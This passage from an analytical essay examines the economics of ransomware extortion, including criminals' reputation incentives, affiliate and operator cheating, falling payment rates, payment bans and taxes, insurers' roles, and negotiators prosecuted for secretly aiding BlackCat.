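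Whether a criminal returns the files after payment depends on how victims form their beliefs. If they can't tell one kind of ransomware from another, a single criminal's conduct doesn't affect what the next victim believes, so he never returns the files. Victims who understand this won't pay, and the business fails. If instead one broken promise makes every later victim refuse, the criminal returns the files unless he cares very little about the future.

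With a cost of 1% of what the most eager victim would pay, Cartwright and Cartwright put the threshold for δ at 0.02. Their worked formula seems to leave out the chance that the next victim refuses to pay. Including that chance raises the threshold to about 0.04, which is still very small.

They then consider victims who judge the criminal by whether he returned files to the last n people who paid. If n is 1, he should always return the files. If n is large, an occasional lapse has little effect on his reputation. By the bound in their proof, with δ = 0.9 and a cost of 10% of the highest valuation, a single lapse is profitable when victims look back over 50 payers. In their simulations of 1,000 victims, however, returning the files every time earned the most as long as the criminal was patient. When he was impatient and returning files was expensive, never returning them usually earned more,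 because victims were slow to notice. They found no gain from returning the files only some of the time.

All of this assumes that later victims can find out what happened to earlier ones. Let d be the share of the lost revenue that actually follows from a given act of cheating, because only some of the people who matter hear about it. The condition becomes

G < d × δ/(1 − δ) × D

In the example with δ = 0.9, honesty now requires d to be above 0.56. That is plausible for keys, at least where a negotiator is involved, because a missing key is obvious within days. For deletion, d is close to zero, so almost any gain is enough to make breaking the promise worthwhile, including the small effort saved by not deleting anything. LockBit's behavior fits this well. The police have reported that it kept its payers' data, but not that it profited from this, and it had little reason to expect that anyone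 would find out.

*Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware* models stolen data, which Cartwright and Cartwright's earlier work does not. It finds that protecting a reputation is critical for the earlier types of ransomware, but that attackers using the newer type, which it calls ransomware 2.0, could manipulate their reputation for profit.

### Whose reputation it is

Reputation can restrain only those who would lose something by damaging theirs. In one Dutch case from 2020, a manufacturer negotiated a price of €22,000, paid it and received only one of three keys. It told the attacker how bad this would look to other victims and got the remaining keys without paying more. The attacker evidently thought his reputation was worth protecting.

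Many affiliates bear only a small share of the loss when they cheat. In the earlier example, a known act of cheating costs a brand $20,000 a period. If the operator collects 20% of all ransoms, it loses $4,000 a period, worth $36,000 at δ = 0.9. If 100 affiliates split the other $16,000 evenly, each loses $160 a period, worth $1,440. An affiliate will therefore cheat for any gain above $1,440, even though the brand as a whole loses $180,000.

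*LockBit 4.0 panel breach shows internal disorder* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that in the chats from the 2025 LockBit leak, some affiliates consistently supplied decryption tools after payment, while others stopped replying once they had the money. One blamed antivirus software for the corrupted files, told the victim to wait because "the boss is very busy", and eventually went silent. All of them worked under the LockBit name, so a victim who looked it up would have learned the affiliates' average record, not the record of the affiliate they were negotiating with.

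An operator has more to lose than its affiliates and could discipline them. LockBit claimed to do so after an attack on a children's hospital in December 2022, when it apologised, provided a free decryptor and announced that it had expelled the affiliate responsible. The National Crime Agency later found that the affiliate had remained active until the takedown, building 127 more attacks and negotiating with 50 victims. The apology took little effort, and outsiders could not check the expulsion. The agency also found numerous cases in which LockBit's decryptors failed and nobody helped the victim.

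Operators can cheat too, and the incentive is strongest just before they close. BlackCat paid its affiliates up to 90% of each ransom, so it would normally have kept as little as $2.2 million of a $22 million payment. By taking everything, it gained up to $19.8 million more. At δ = 0.9, that was worth doing unless staying in business would have earned it more than $2.2 million a period. BlackCat blamed the police for its shutdown and said it would sell its source code. Security experts instead called it an exit scam, in which the operator takes the money owed to its partners and disappears. In *Blackcat Affiliate Behind Change Healthcare Ransomware Claims Group Stole $22 Million Ransom*, the HIPAA Journal expected the group to return under a new name.

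Rebranding weakens the condition further, because the lost revenue comes back once victims trust the new name. If that takes five periods and δ = 0.9, the loss of $20,000 a period is worth only about $74,000, less than the $100,000 gain, so a brand that was honest in the first example now cheats. It would stay honest only if rebuilding trust took eight periods or more. But a new name has no good record, so a brand that victims trust would rather keep its own.

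The best-documented rebranding was probably a response to sanctions rather than a bad reputation. In 2019, the United States imposed sanctions on the Russian group Evil Corp, which made it effectively illegal for American organisations to pay it. According to Sophos, the group used WastedLocker from May 2020, then three more kinds of ransomware between December 2020 and about March 2021, and eventually worked as a LockBit affiliate. Sophos thinks the group probably made these changes to keep victims from realising whom they were paying. If a group can hide its identity this way, it can also escape a record of broken promises.

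Takedowns also show that damage to a brand may not follow the people who worked under it. The number of LockBit affiliates fell from 194 to 69 within three months of Operation Cronos, but the National Crime Agency acknowledges that many of those who left have probably moved to other schemes. Trend Micro's *Operation Cronos aftermath* notes that a ban from criminal forums had already left LockBit's operator struggling to reassure his affiliates. It is impossible to say how much of the damage came from the news about undeleted data, because the police seized the servers at the same time and governments sanctioned the operator three months later.

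Negotiators can sometimes recognise a group that has changed its name. Coveware by Veeam list what an established group leaves behind, such as its pricing, communication style, decryptor reliability and behaviour on leak sites. Meurs and colleagues suggest that incident response firms help to enforce the reputation system by remembering this. This is probably the most useful kind of reputation, since a firm that sees many cases can notice that two brands write alike. But the firm's files are private, so a victim without a negotiator can't consult them, and they contain only what the firm's clients could observe, which never included the deletion of stolen data.

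A negotiator with few records on a group can combine them with the Dutch results. Suppose the negotiator counts those results as 20 past cases, of which 9.2%, or 1.85 cases, had key problems. If the group's records show five payers who all got working keys, the estimated rate of key problems is 1.85 out of 25, or 7%. If two of the five had problems, it is 3.85 out of 25, or 15%. The weight of 20 is a judgement, and a negotiator who thinks groups differ a lot should use a smaller number.

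Some attackers have no track record to check. One-person and small-group attackers were Coveware's largest category in the second quarter of 2026, at 17% of cases, up from 13% in the first. Coveware by Veeam warns that such attackers may be improvising, may overstate what they have or may be unable to deliver what they promise. Cartwright and Cartwright's model predicts that newcomers will cheat if victims can't tell one from another. Loose groups raise a similar problem. Allison Nixon, a researcher, told Krebs on Security (2026) that a group called SLSH shouldn't be trusted to keep its promises to destroy data because of how it differs from the traditional Russian gangs.

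### Two readings of the same business

Meurs and colleagues describe "an orderly system where ransom contracts are mostly respected". Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* argues nearly the opposite, that advisers rely too much on typical outcomes and that bad ones are far more common than decision-makers expect. Its main example is LockBit. Many lawyers and incident responders had recommended paying because LockBit had a strong financial incentive to keep its promises, and this advice seemed right until it could be checked.

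The two sides disagree mostly because they are considering different promises. The Dutch results are almost entirely about keys and further demands, which victims notice, while Coveware's two recent examples, LockBit and Klue, are about deleting stolen data. Gangs that usually send a working key but seldom delete anything would produce both sets of findings, and the reputation condition predicts that kind of gang. Coveware's clients seem to make the same distinction, since they pay less often when the attacker has only stolen data.

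Some cases do not fit this pattern. Victims could test whether LockBit's decryptors worked, yet some failed. The National Crime Agency gives no count of these failures, so the rate could be above or below the Dutch one. A third Coveware example, from January 2020, also involved encryption. The attackers used Dharma, a kind of ransomware with a fairly reliable record, and vanished a week or two into the talks. They came back several weeks later and said that a virus had struck down their whole team and that they could no longer deliver anything. Coveware took this for a bad excuse until the pandemic spread. It now thinks the story was quite likely true, since the group seemed to be working from the area where the outbreak began. If so, the attackers could not have delivered a key, however much they valued their reputation.

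The Dutch cases are also old, and the mix of attackers has changed. Suppose lone operators cause key problems 30% of the time (an invented figure) and everyone else 9%. With lone operators at 17% of cases, the overall rate is below 13%. An adviser who quotes that average to a victim of a lone operator understates the risk by more than half, the kind of mistake Coveware warns about. The adviser should instead use the average for the kind of attacker the victim is facing.

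Coveware goes too far in treating averages as misleading in themselves. Expected cost is an average, and it is the right guide for any victim that a bad outcome wouldn't bankrupt. Coveware supports its claim about rare outcomes with anecdotes and gives no rates. It also belongs to a company that sells backups, so it has some interest in victims not relying on ransoms. Coveware could answer much of this by publishing the share of its paying clients whose keys worked, for each ransomware group and year.

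## Testing whether refusing to pay reduces extortion

Coveware advises victims to treat not paying as the default, partly to protect organisations that have not yet been attacked. It writes in *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) that even small payments keep the extortion economy going. The idea is that if enough targets refuse, extortion becomes unprofitable and attackers give it up. The break-even payment rate is the cost of an attack divided by the average payment. If an attack costs $50,000 and the average payment is $300,000, attackers lose money when fewer than one victim in six pays.

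### Why victims pay even when refusing would help them all

Suppose attackers hit 1,000 organisations, of which 250 have poor backups and the rest never pay. Each of the 250 could lose $1,000,000, and expects to lose 80% of that if it refuses to pay (hN = 0.8) or 30% if it pays (hP = 0.3). The ransom is $300,000, so a victim expects to lose $600,000 by paying, including the ransom, and $800,000 by refusing. All 250 pay, the attackers take in an average of $75,000 per attack, and the attacks continue.

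If 84 of the 250 refused, the attackers would take in just under $50,000 per attack and would stop. The refusals would cost those 84 victims $16.8 million in total, but ending the attacks would save the 250 vulnerable organisations $150 million in every later round. However, a single victim's refusal affects whether the attacks stop only if exactly 83 others also refuse. Otherwise it just costs that victim $200,000, so each victim does better by paying.

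An organisation could try to escape this by announcing in advance that it will never pay. In a 1988 article on hostage-taking, the economists Harvey Lapan and Todd Sandler examined when such a pledge works. In their model, a government decides how much to spend on protection, and terrorists then decide whether to attack. If an attack succeeds, the government gives in or refuses. In simplified form, the terrorists attack when

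s × (g × M + (1 − g) × N) > C

Here s is the chance that the attack succeeds, g is the chance that the government then gives in, M is what the terrorists gain if the government gives in, N is what they gain if it refuses, and C is the cost of trying.

A pledge never to negotiate is an attempt to set g to zero. It prevents attacks only if the terrorists believe it and N is too small to justify an attack by itself. In ransomware, N is small but not zero, because the attacker may sell the data, and publishing it makes the next threat more believable.

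The bigger problem is that the government makes the pledge before it knows who the hostages will be. It may refuse when the stakes are low and give in when they are unbearable. With s = 0.5, M = $500,000, N = 0 and C = $50,000, attacking is profitable whenever g is above 0.2. If the government gives in to one successful hostage-taking in four, g is 0.25 and the pledge fails to deter anyone, even if the government keeps it the other three times. Each time the government gives in, later attackers also raise their estimate of g. A hospital that promises never to pay has the same problem if it later discovers that its backups are empty.

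### What happened as fewer victims paid

Nobody has tested experimentally whether refusing to pay reduces extortion, but the share of victims who pay has fallen so far that one might expect to see an effect. Coveware's *Improved Security and Backups Result in Record Low Number of Ransomware Payments* (2023) reports that the share of the company's clients who paid fell from 85% in the first quarter of 2019 to 37% in the last quarter of 2022. It reached 19% in the second quarter of 2026 and rose slightly in the third, a rise that Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) treats as normal variation.

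In early 2023, Coveware expected the decline in the payment rate to reinforce itself. As fewer victims paid, each success would cost the attackers more, some of them would drop out, and the number of attacks would fall. This can be checked by multiplying the payment rate by the average payment, which gives the attackers' average income per Coveware case, counting refusals as zero.

| Quarter | Payment rate | Average payment | Income per case |
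|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 37% | $409,000 | $151,000 |
| Q4 2023 | 29% | $569,000 | $165,000 |
| Q3 2025 | 23% | $377,000 | $87,000 |
| Q4 2025 | 20% | $592,000 | $118,000 |
| Q1 2026 | 23% | about $681,000 | $157,000 |
| Q2 2026 | 19% | $1,881,000 | $357,000 |

A falling payment rate doesn't guarantee falling income. The payment rate halved over this period, but income per case did not fall with it. The quarter with the lowest payment rate was the most lucrative in the table, because a few law firms paid very large sums to keep stolen files private. Payments this large are irregular, and the average payment fell back to about $1 million in the third quarter of 2026.

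The worldwide totals support the claim better, but only recently. Schneier's *Ransomware Payments Are Down* reports Chainalysis's first estimate for 2022, $457 million, down from $766 million in 2021. Chainalysis later raised the 2022 figure by 24%, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*, which still left it well below 2021. Revenue then roughly doubled to a record in 2023, while the payment rate reported by Coveware kept falling. Computing's *Proportion paying ransoms declines in Q1 2024* (2024) attributes this to the large number of attacks. Revenue has since fallen, to $892 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025.

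Leak-site posts rose from roughly 5,300 to 8,000 in 2025, while traced payments per claimed victim fell 39%, from about $168,000 to $103,000. If traced payments for 2025 reach the expected $900 million, the drop will be about 33%.

This is a rough figure, because many payers never appear on a leak site. If every refuser appeared on a leak site, no payer did, and victims paid at Coveware's average rate for each year, 30% in 2024 and 24% in 2025, there would have been about 7,600 victims in 2024 and 10,500 in 2025. Revenue per victim would then have fallen from about $117,000 to $78,000. These amounts are quite different from the earlier estimate, but the 34% drop is similar. Fake posts could also exaggerate the drop. Even with a final total of $900 million, though, a third of the 2025 posts and none of the 2024 posts would have to be fake to remove it. That seems unlikely, so attackers probably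 earned less per victim in 2025.

Ransomware gangs responded by attacking more. Three companies that count leak-site claims all recorded their highest quarterly totals yet in the third quarter of 2026. Check Point counted 2,830 victims (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*), Comparitech counted 2,627 (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*), and GuidePoint counted 2,760.

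Falling costs may explain why lower income per victim didn't reduce the number of attacks. Chainalysis cites the firm Darkweb IQ, which put the average price of access to a victim's network at $1,427 in early 2023 and $439 in early 2026. Access is only part of the cost of an attack. But if the other costs fell in the same proportion, the break-even payment rate would have fallen by more than two thirds, and more victims would have had to refuse just to keep attacks from becoming more profitable.

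### How attackers adapted

Attackers have targeted both smaller and larger victims. Corsin Camichel, founder of eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that groups now focus on small and medium-sized firms because they assume smaller victims pay faster. Coveware saw this in Akira, which attacks many victims, asks for less and gets paid more often than average. TRM Labs' *New Disruption Opportunities in the Evolving Ransomware Ecosystem* reports that 15 kinds of ransomware received payments of $1,000 to $10,000, up from six, while payments of $250,000 to $500,000 became less common. Other groups spend more on each attack and choose rich targets. A member of the Medusa gang offered a BBC employee 15% of a future ransom in exchange for access through his work computer, and later raised the offer to 25%.

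The second change was the move to data theft. Coveware describes it as a direct response to refusal, because better backups had made the decryption key less valuable and stolen files gave attackers something else to sell. For a few years this worked. The group CL0P then used the same method five times, which comes about as close to a repeated experiment as this subject offers. Each time it exploited a flaw in widely used business software, copied data from many organisations at once and encrypted nothing. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) gives these estimates:

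| Software attacked | Year | Organisations affected | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion | 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% |
| GoAnywhere | 2023 | 100 to 150 | Nearly 20% |
| MOVEit | 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | About 2.5% |
| Cleo | 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded |
| Oracle E-Business Suite | 2025 | Hundreds | Among the lowest of the five |

Even a payment rate of 2.5% among 2,000 to 3,000 organisations means 50 to 75 payers, about twice as many as in either earlier campaign. CL0P made up for refusals by attacking more organisations. The number of payers collapsed only in the Cleo campaign, at least among Coveware's clients, and CL0P still went ahead with a fifth campaign.

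The costs make that less strange. The Accellion exploit reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars, and adding victims costs little after that. If a campaign costs $500,000, one $500,000 payment covers it, so with 500 victims the break-even payment rate is 0.2%. Refusal can discourage this kind of extortion only if it is almost universal, or if earlier results convince the group that nobody will pay next time, which evidently hadn't happened with CL0P by 2025.

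Attackers have also become harsher toward victims. Between 2021 and 2022, Coveware saw the practice of demanding more money after a victim had paid spread from groups that attack small businesses to groups that attack larger ones, including Conti and Hive. It interpreted this as a sign of financial strain. The response firm Arete told Chainalysis that some groups now contact victims' employees and customers, or study the stolen files to make more specific threats. Coveware also mentions swatting, in which someone makes a false emergency call to send armed police to an executive's home. Refusal by most victims may therefore make things worse for the remaining ones, even if it reduces extortion overall.

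The ransomware trade has also split into smaller groups. The ten largest accounted for less than half of claimed victims in the third quarter of 2026, according to Check Point figures reported in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026). Smaller groups have less reputation to protect, which probably gives victims another reason to refuse to pay.

Coveware expects attackers to return to encrypting data, because victims pay more often for a decryption key than to keep stolen data from being published. If so, the current low payment rate is partly temporary.

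### Why the payment rate fell

Even if refusal does hurt extorters, it matters why victims refuse. Those who refuse because they have good backups would keep refusing without any appeal to the common good, but those who refuse out of principle might not.

Backups are the most obvious explanation, and the Dutch cases support it. But they can't fully explain the decline. The payment rate also fell for theft alone, where backups don't help, from 19% in the third quarter of 2025 to 15% in the second quarter of 2026.

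Police action came too late to explain most of the fall. Coveware's payment rate had already dropped from 85% to 29% before police seized LockBit's servers in February 2024, and it rose to 36% in the second quarter of that year. Coveware partly credits a slower change at the FBI, which began to put more effort into helping victims and raising criminals' costs. Takedowns better explain the fall in total revenue in 2024, when the two leading brands, LockBit and BlackCat, collapsed.

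Victims' distrust of attackers' promises to delete stolen data fits the data-theft cases well, and the Oracle campaign is the best evidence for it. Cleo victims may have refused to pay because the stolen data wasn't very sensitive, and many MOVEit victims could work out for themselves what CL0P had taken. Neither was generally true of Oracle's customers, and they still mostly ignored the attackers. But victims had also learned that paying doesn't remove their duty to notify regulators or protect them from lawsuits, so the Oracle result can't show whether they refused because they distrusted the attackers or because they understood the law better.

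Changes in who is counted probably matter more to reported payment rates than the headlines suggest. Sophos' survey *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 48% of victims with encrypted data paid, close to the four-year average of roughly 50%. Coveware's rate roughly halved over a similar period. Coveware also counts theft-only cases, but they don't explain the difference. In the third quarter of 2025, it confirmed encryption in nearly nine out of ten cases, and 23% of all clients and 19% of theft-only clients paid. About 23% of clients with encrypted data must therefore have paid, half the rate in the survey. Either Coveware's clients have become less like other victims, perhaps because the company advises them not to pay, or the survey fails to capture a real decline.

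The latest part of Coveware's decline could be entirely a change in the attackers. Akira accounted for 34% of its cases in the third quarter of 2025 and 8% in the second quarter of 2026. In the public transcripts, 33% of Akira's victims paid. If that rate held for Coveware's clients, the victims of all other groups must have paid about 18% of the time to give the overall rate of 23%. Keep both rates the same, reduce Akira's share to 8%, and the overall rate becomes 19%, exactly what Coveware reported. Nobody's willingness to pay has to change. (If the transcripts overstate Akira's rate, a lower figure would still explain part of the drop.)

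The share of GuidePoint's clients who paid fell even faster, from 50% to just under 21% in a year, according to *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026). The average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000, but attackers' average income per case, including cases where the client didn't pay, fell from $120,000 to about $66,000. The samples are small, with 18 cases in the earlier period and 29 in the later one, when only about six clients paid.

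The fall from 85% to 37% is too large and lasted too long for any of this to explain it away. Victims did become less willing to pay, most likely because of backups at first and distrust of attackers later.

### What payment bans have done

A ban is meant to solve the collective-action problem by making refusal compulsory. In November 2023, the members of the Counter Ransomware Initiative, an international group of governments, endorsed a joint statement that their governments should not pay ransoms (Institute for Security and Technology, *April 2024 RTF Progress Report Doubling Down*, 2024). The statement sets policy for governments' own money and doesn't bind private companies.

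Some American states have gone further and banned public bodies from paying ransoms. North Carolina and Florida did so in 2022, and Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Dear Mary* (2024) lists Tennessee as well. North Carolina also forbids its public bodies to communicate with the attackers. Florida requires its public bodies to report an incident within 12 hours, according to The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments*. Private companies in the United States may generally still pay.

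The Ransomware Task Force, a group of industry and government experts, says attacks haven't decreased in states with bans on ransom payments. Brett Callow, then an analyst at the security company Emsisoft and a supporter of a national ban, told Cybersecurity Dive that Russian criminals may not know that a state has a ban, or even which state a victim is in. Coveware, which opposes bans, also says in *New Ransomware Reporting Requirements Kick in as Victims Increasingly Avoid Paying* (2024) that attackers often don't check where a victim is before attacking. If Callow and Coveware are right, attacks would have continued in these states even if a national ban would work, so the state bans provide almost no evidence about whether it would.

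The attack counts are also small. If public bodies in a state suffer 20 attacks a year, chance could easily move the count to 12 or 28, so only a very large effect would stand out. It would be more useful to know whether public bodies in those states stopped paying. Sophos found that 72% of local and state government victims in its international survey paid, the highest share of any sector, so a ban that people obey should produce a visible drop in payments.

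Britain will eventually provide a better test. On 3 December 2026, the government confirmed that it will ban hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, reports that the government has dropped its plan to make other victims obtain a licence before paying. Medium and large organisations will have to report an attack within 72 hours and again after 28 days, and will disclose payments only after making them. The measures still need to pass as part of a National Security Bill. Researchers could compare sectors under the ban with the others, but if reporting starts on the same day as the ban, they will not have good figures from before it.

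Italy took a stronger measure against kidnapping in 1991, when a new law required magistrates to freeze the assets of a kidnapped person and their close family so that they couldn't raise a ransom. In Lapan and Sandler's terms, this pushes g towards zero without relying on a desperate family to keep its word. Kidnapping for ransom later became rare in Italy, but it had peaked in the late 1970s and fallen a long way before 1991, so the law can't explain the whole decline. The law also gave families a reason to hide a kidnapping from the police, which would lower the recorded number even if kidnappings didn't become less common. The method would be hard to copy for ransomware, since freezing a hospital's accounts would cause much of the disruption that the attacker threatens.

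### Arguments for and against a wider ban

Emsisoft argues that a ban only has to stop enough payments to make ransomware unprofitable, and that most companies obey the law, according to Tech Newsday's *Ban ransomware payments, Emsisoft urges governments*.

The ceiling formula suggests that a ban on paying could work even if victims broke it. Take victims who would pay up to $500,000, and suppose paying carries a $1,000,000 fine and a 30% chance of getting caught. The expected fine is $300,000, so they will pay the attacker at most $200,000. If a quarter of victims pay that much, the attacker takes in an average of $50,000 per attack, just enough to cover the cost of an attack in the earlier examples.

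Coveware objects that some victims would pay despite a ban. It expects an illegal market in payment services to appear overnight, and points out that some "data recovery" firms already claimed to crack the encryption while secretly paying the attackers. It also says that around 2018 large companies set up entities in places like the Cayman Islands in case they had to pay a ransom, and expects them to do so again. Victims would stop reporting attacks, since a report could amount to a confession. The FBI has added that a company that pays illegally can then be blackmailed over the payment. In the example above, the attacker could also threaten to reveal the payment, which would expose the company to a $1,000,000 fine.

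Coveware concedes that a ban would probably reduce payments quickly, though not attacks. It also says it has no financial interest, because its revenue doesn't depend on whether a client pays. Its own proposal is closer to a partial ban than its tone suggests. Victims would be safe from penalties if they checked whom they were paying, worked with the police afterwards and had a valid reason to pay. Suppressing stolen data wouldn't count as a valid reason. This seems sensible, because it lets victims pay where payment most often works and discourages payment where they can't check what they got for it.

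### Taxes and caps

A tax on ransoms is a milder option. Meurs and colleagues list it among the existing proposals, along with a ban on ransom insurance, but they found no sign that insurance makes victims more likely to pay, which weakens the case for that ban. If the most a victim will spend is $500,000 and the state adds a 100% tax to any ransom, the attacker can get at most $250,000. A victim who would have paid $500,000 without the tax still spends $500,000, but half goes to the state, which could use it to help victims recover. The attacker bears the whole tax in this case, but in practice the two sides would share it, because victims often pay less than their maximum.

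A 150% tax would bring the attacker's income per attack down from $125,000 to $50,000, which is what the attack costs. If an attack costs only $5,000, the tax would have to be 2,400%, and at that rate most victims who wanted to pay would look for an illegal route, as they would under a ban.

A legal cap of $200,000 on ransoms would have the same effect on this attacker as the 150% tax, and it would also help the victim bargain, because the victim could truthfully say that the law forbids paying more. But the median traced payment in 2025 was about $60,000, so the cap would leave more than half of payments unaffected and make small firms relatively more attractive targets. Attackers could also come to expect $200,000 from every victim who can afford it.

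A tax also applies to small payments, and officials don't have to intervene before the victim pays. The disclosure rule that Britain now plans for medium and large organisations might be enough to collect such a tax.

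## Learning from negotiators who act for others

Victims who negotiate with an attacker often hire someone to do it for them, and the person on the other side may be an affiliate working under a brand he doesn't own. Ransom chats are therefore also records of delegated bargaining, in which a principal relies on someone whose work it can only partly monitor. The victim's negotiator needs information the attacker would pay for, especially the highest ransom the victim would agree to.

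### What response firms change

In the Dutch cases, victims with an incident response firm were much more likely to negotiate and to get a discount, but not measurably more likely to pay. The estimated effect on negotiating is implausibly large. Meurs and colleagues report a probit coefficient of 3.47, which implies that a victim with a 5% chance of negotiating without a firm would have a 97% chance with one.

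Advice alone probably can't explain the gap. Victims who want to talk have a reason to call a firm, and those who plan to restore from backups and ignore the note may never call one. Record-keeping may add to the gap, because some of the cases come from a response firm's own files. The firm will have a record of any chat it ran, while a police report from the first days may miss a chat that began later.

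Discounts were about 9% smaller in euros when a firm was involved, but judging by the p-value of 0.696, the true difference could be anywhere from about 40% smaller to 45% larger. The data therefore can't show whether professional negotiators get better prices.

Meurs and colleagues doubt that negotiators have improved, because the average payment has risen more than 10,000% since 2018. This argument is weak because attackers moved from small firms to large ones over the same period, so the average would have risen even if negotiators had improved. A fairer test would need an insurer to assign its clients to response firms in rotation, so that the choice of firm did not depend on the victim.

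A firm brings experience from other cases, so it can make arguments that a first-time victim couldn't make alone. In one LockBit chat that Forescout read, an affiliate called Iofikdis rejected a consultant's counteroffer. The consultant replied that he had dealt with LockBit before and that its decryptors often failed to restore everything. A record like that implies a high hP, the chance of harm despite payment, which lowers the most the client should pay.

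The usefulness of such a memory depends on how its cases are filed. CyberScoop reports that a crew involving Deniss Zolotarjovs signed its ransom notes as Conti, Karakurt, Royal, Akira and several other names, and collected nearly $16 million in confirmed ransoms. A firm that files its cases by brand would have split this crew's record across half a dozen files.

Repeat dealing also gives the firm its own relationship with the attackers. If it negotiates with the same group 20 times a year, both the firm and its clients benefit when the two sides behave predictably. Meurs and colleagues admit it is unclear whether such an orderly criminal trade is good for society.

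### What insurers change

An insurer is a second principal, and it doesn't want quite what the victim wants. Let cR be the share of the ransom that the policy covers, and cL the share of the other losses. The victim's ceiling becomes

r < (1 − cL) / (1 − cR) × (hN − hP) × L

With L = $1,000,000, hN = 0.8 and hP = 0.3, an uninsured victim would pay up to $500,000. A policy that covers 80% of both the ransom and the losses does not change this ceiling. If the policy covers 80% of the ransom but only half of the losses, the ceiling rises to $1.25 million. At that ceiling, the insurer would pay $1 million to reduce its expected payout for losses by $250,000, so it has good reason to withhold approval. If the policy instead covers half of the ransom and 80% of the losses, the ceiling falls to $200,000.

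Meurs and colleagues give a similar explanation for why insurance has no apparent effect on payment, noting that policies also cover revenue lost in the outage. They suggest that insurers set higher limits for lost business than for ransoms, or make the victim bear part of any ransom, as in the $200,000 case. The professionals interviewed for *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* disagreed about whether insured victims pay more. In the paper's model, either can be true, depending on how severe the outage is and whether the attacker took sensitive data.

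Insured victims in the Dutch cases got smaller discounts, though that result may be chance. One possible explanation is that attackers who find the policy in the stolen files bargain harder. Another is that organisations that depend heavily on their computers are more likely to buy cover and also lose more in an outage.

### How kidnap insurers hold ransoms down

Insurers have covered kidnapping since the 1930s, and that business once had problems much like those of cyber insurance today. *Insurance as Crime Governance*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, compares the two kinds of insurance. Anja Shortland of King's College London wrote it with two RUSI researchers.

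*Kidnapping for ransom works like a market*, Shortland's short account of the trade for Good Authority, describes how news of a quick, large ransom spreads and sets off a kidnapping boom, as it did in Somalia. The harm falls on later victims rather than the payer, but the consultant handling a case charges by the day, which makes it tempting to settle early.

Suppose an insurer can end a case a month sooner by paying an extra $100,000, which saves it $130,000 in fees and other costs, a net gain of $30,000. Suppose news of the payment also raises later ransoms by $1 million across the market. An insurer with 5% of the market would bear $50,000 of that increase and should hold out, while one with 2% would bear only $20,000 and should settle.

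Around 20 underwriters at Lloyd's of London, an insurance marketplace, dominate kidnap insurance, as Shortland wrote for SIOE, a society of institutional economists. They share information and follow a common protocol. Shortland's *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* adds that such cooperation is expensive to enforce, so economic theory would predict that a single firm takes over the market.

Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Kidnap Insurance* (2017) notes that those who negotiate for uninsured victims, who may be governments, have no stake in later cases. When they pay a high ransom, it becomes harder to keep other demands down.

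The insured also try to hide how much money is available. Shortland, in *Held to ransom*, describes employers who have a poorer party lead the talks and who don't tell their staff about the policy, so a hostage can't reveal it. This concealment mostly fails in ransomware cases, because the attacker may have copied the policy before negotiations begin.

The evidence that this system works is decent but comes mostly from people inside it. RUSI's comparison rests on a workshop with 25 specialists, including underwriters, brokers and negotiators, who were partly judging their own work. Shortland gives a success rate of 97.5% for the kidnap insurers, but that figure doesn't measure what they saved on ransoms and isn't compared with the rate for similar uninsured victims.

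Cyber insurers have built nothing comparable to the kidnap protocols. King's College London's *From Somali pirates to ransomware* reports that they paid the small early ransoms without asking questions. RUSI found no agreement on how best to negotiate and no tactics for driving ransoms down, least of all for stolen data. It also found a crowded market in which insurers put their own interests first. *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (MacColl et al.) adds that the industry has trouble learning from past incidents. The workshop participants agreed that the kidnap protocols couldn't serve as a blueprint. Cyber insurers could still share what each case cost and how it ended, as kidnap insurers do.

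### Negotiators who worked for the attackers

Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Cybersecurity Staff Charged With Moonlighting as Hackers* (2025) reported in early November that American prosecutors had charged two men from the incident response industry with carrying out ransomware attacks. Prosecutors charged a third man in March 2026. All three pleaded guilty to conspiracy to interfere with commerce by extortion.

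| Defendant | Job | Conduct | Guilty plea | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Goldberg | Incident response manager at Sygnia | Attacked companies as a BlackCat affiliate | December 2025 | 4 years, April 2026 |
| Kevin Martin | Negotiator at DigitalMint | Same attacks | December 2025 | 4 years, April 2026 |
| Angelo Martino | Negotiator at DigitalMint | Same attacks; sold five clients' positions to BlackCat | April 2026 | 70 months, July 2026 |

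The three worked together in one BlackCat operation. According to American Banker's *Ransomware victims got played by their own negotiators*, Goldberg broke into networks, Martin stole and encrypted the data, and Martino negotiated and laundered the money. They attacked five companies in 2023, and one paid about $1.27 million. They gave BlackCat 20% and split the rest, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. They also caused a leak of patient data from a doctor's office.

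Martino's other scheme was much bigger. DigitalMint had assigned him to negotiate for five organisations that BlackCat had attacked. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Man Working as a Ransomware Negotiator Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy* says he gave the attackers the clients' insurance limits and internal negotiating positions, and that the attackers paid him. All five clients paid ransoms, which totalled $75.25 million and ranged from $213,000 for a medical company to $26.79 million for a nonprofit.

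In the charge made public in March, prosecutors went further and alleged that he had helped plan the attacks on these clients, according to Thaler (2026), in *DigitalMint negotiator charged with running BlackCat attacks and corrupting negotiations*. In its later accounts of his plea and sentence, the Justice Department said he sold these clients' information and attacked a separate set of victims.

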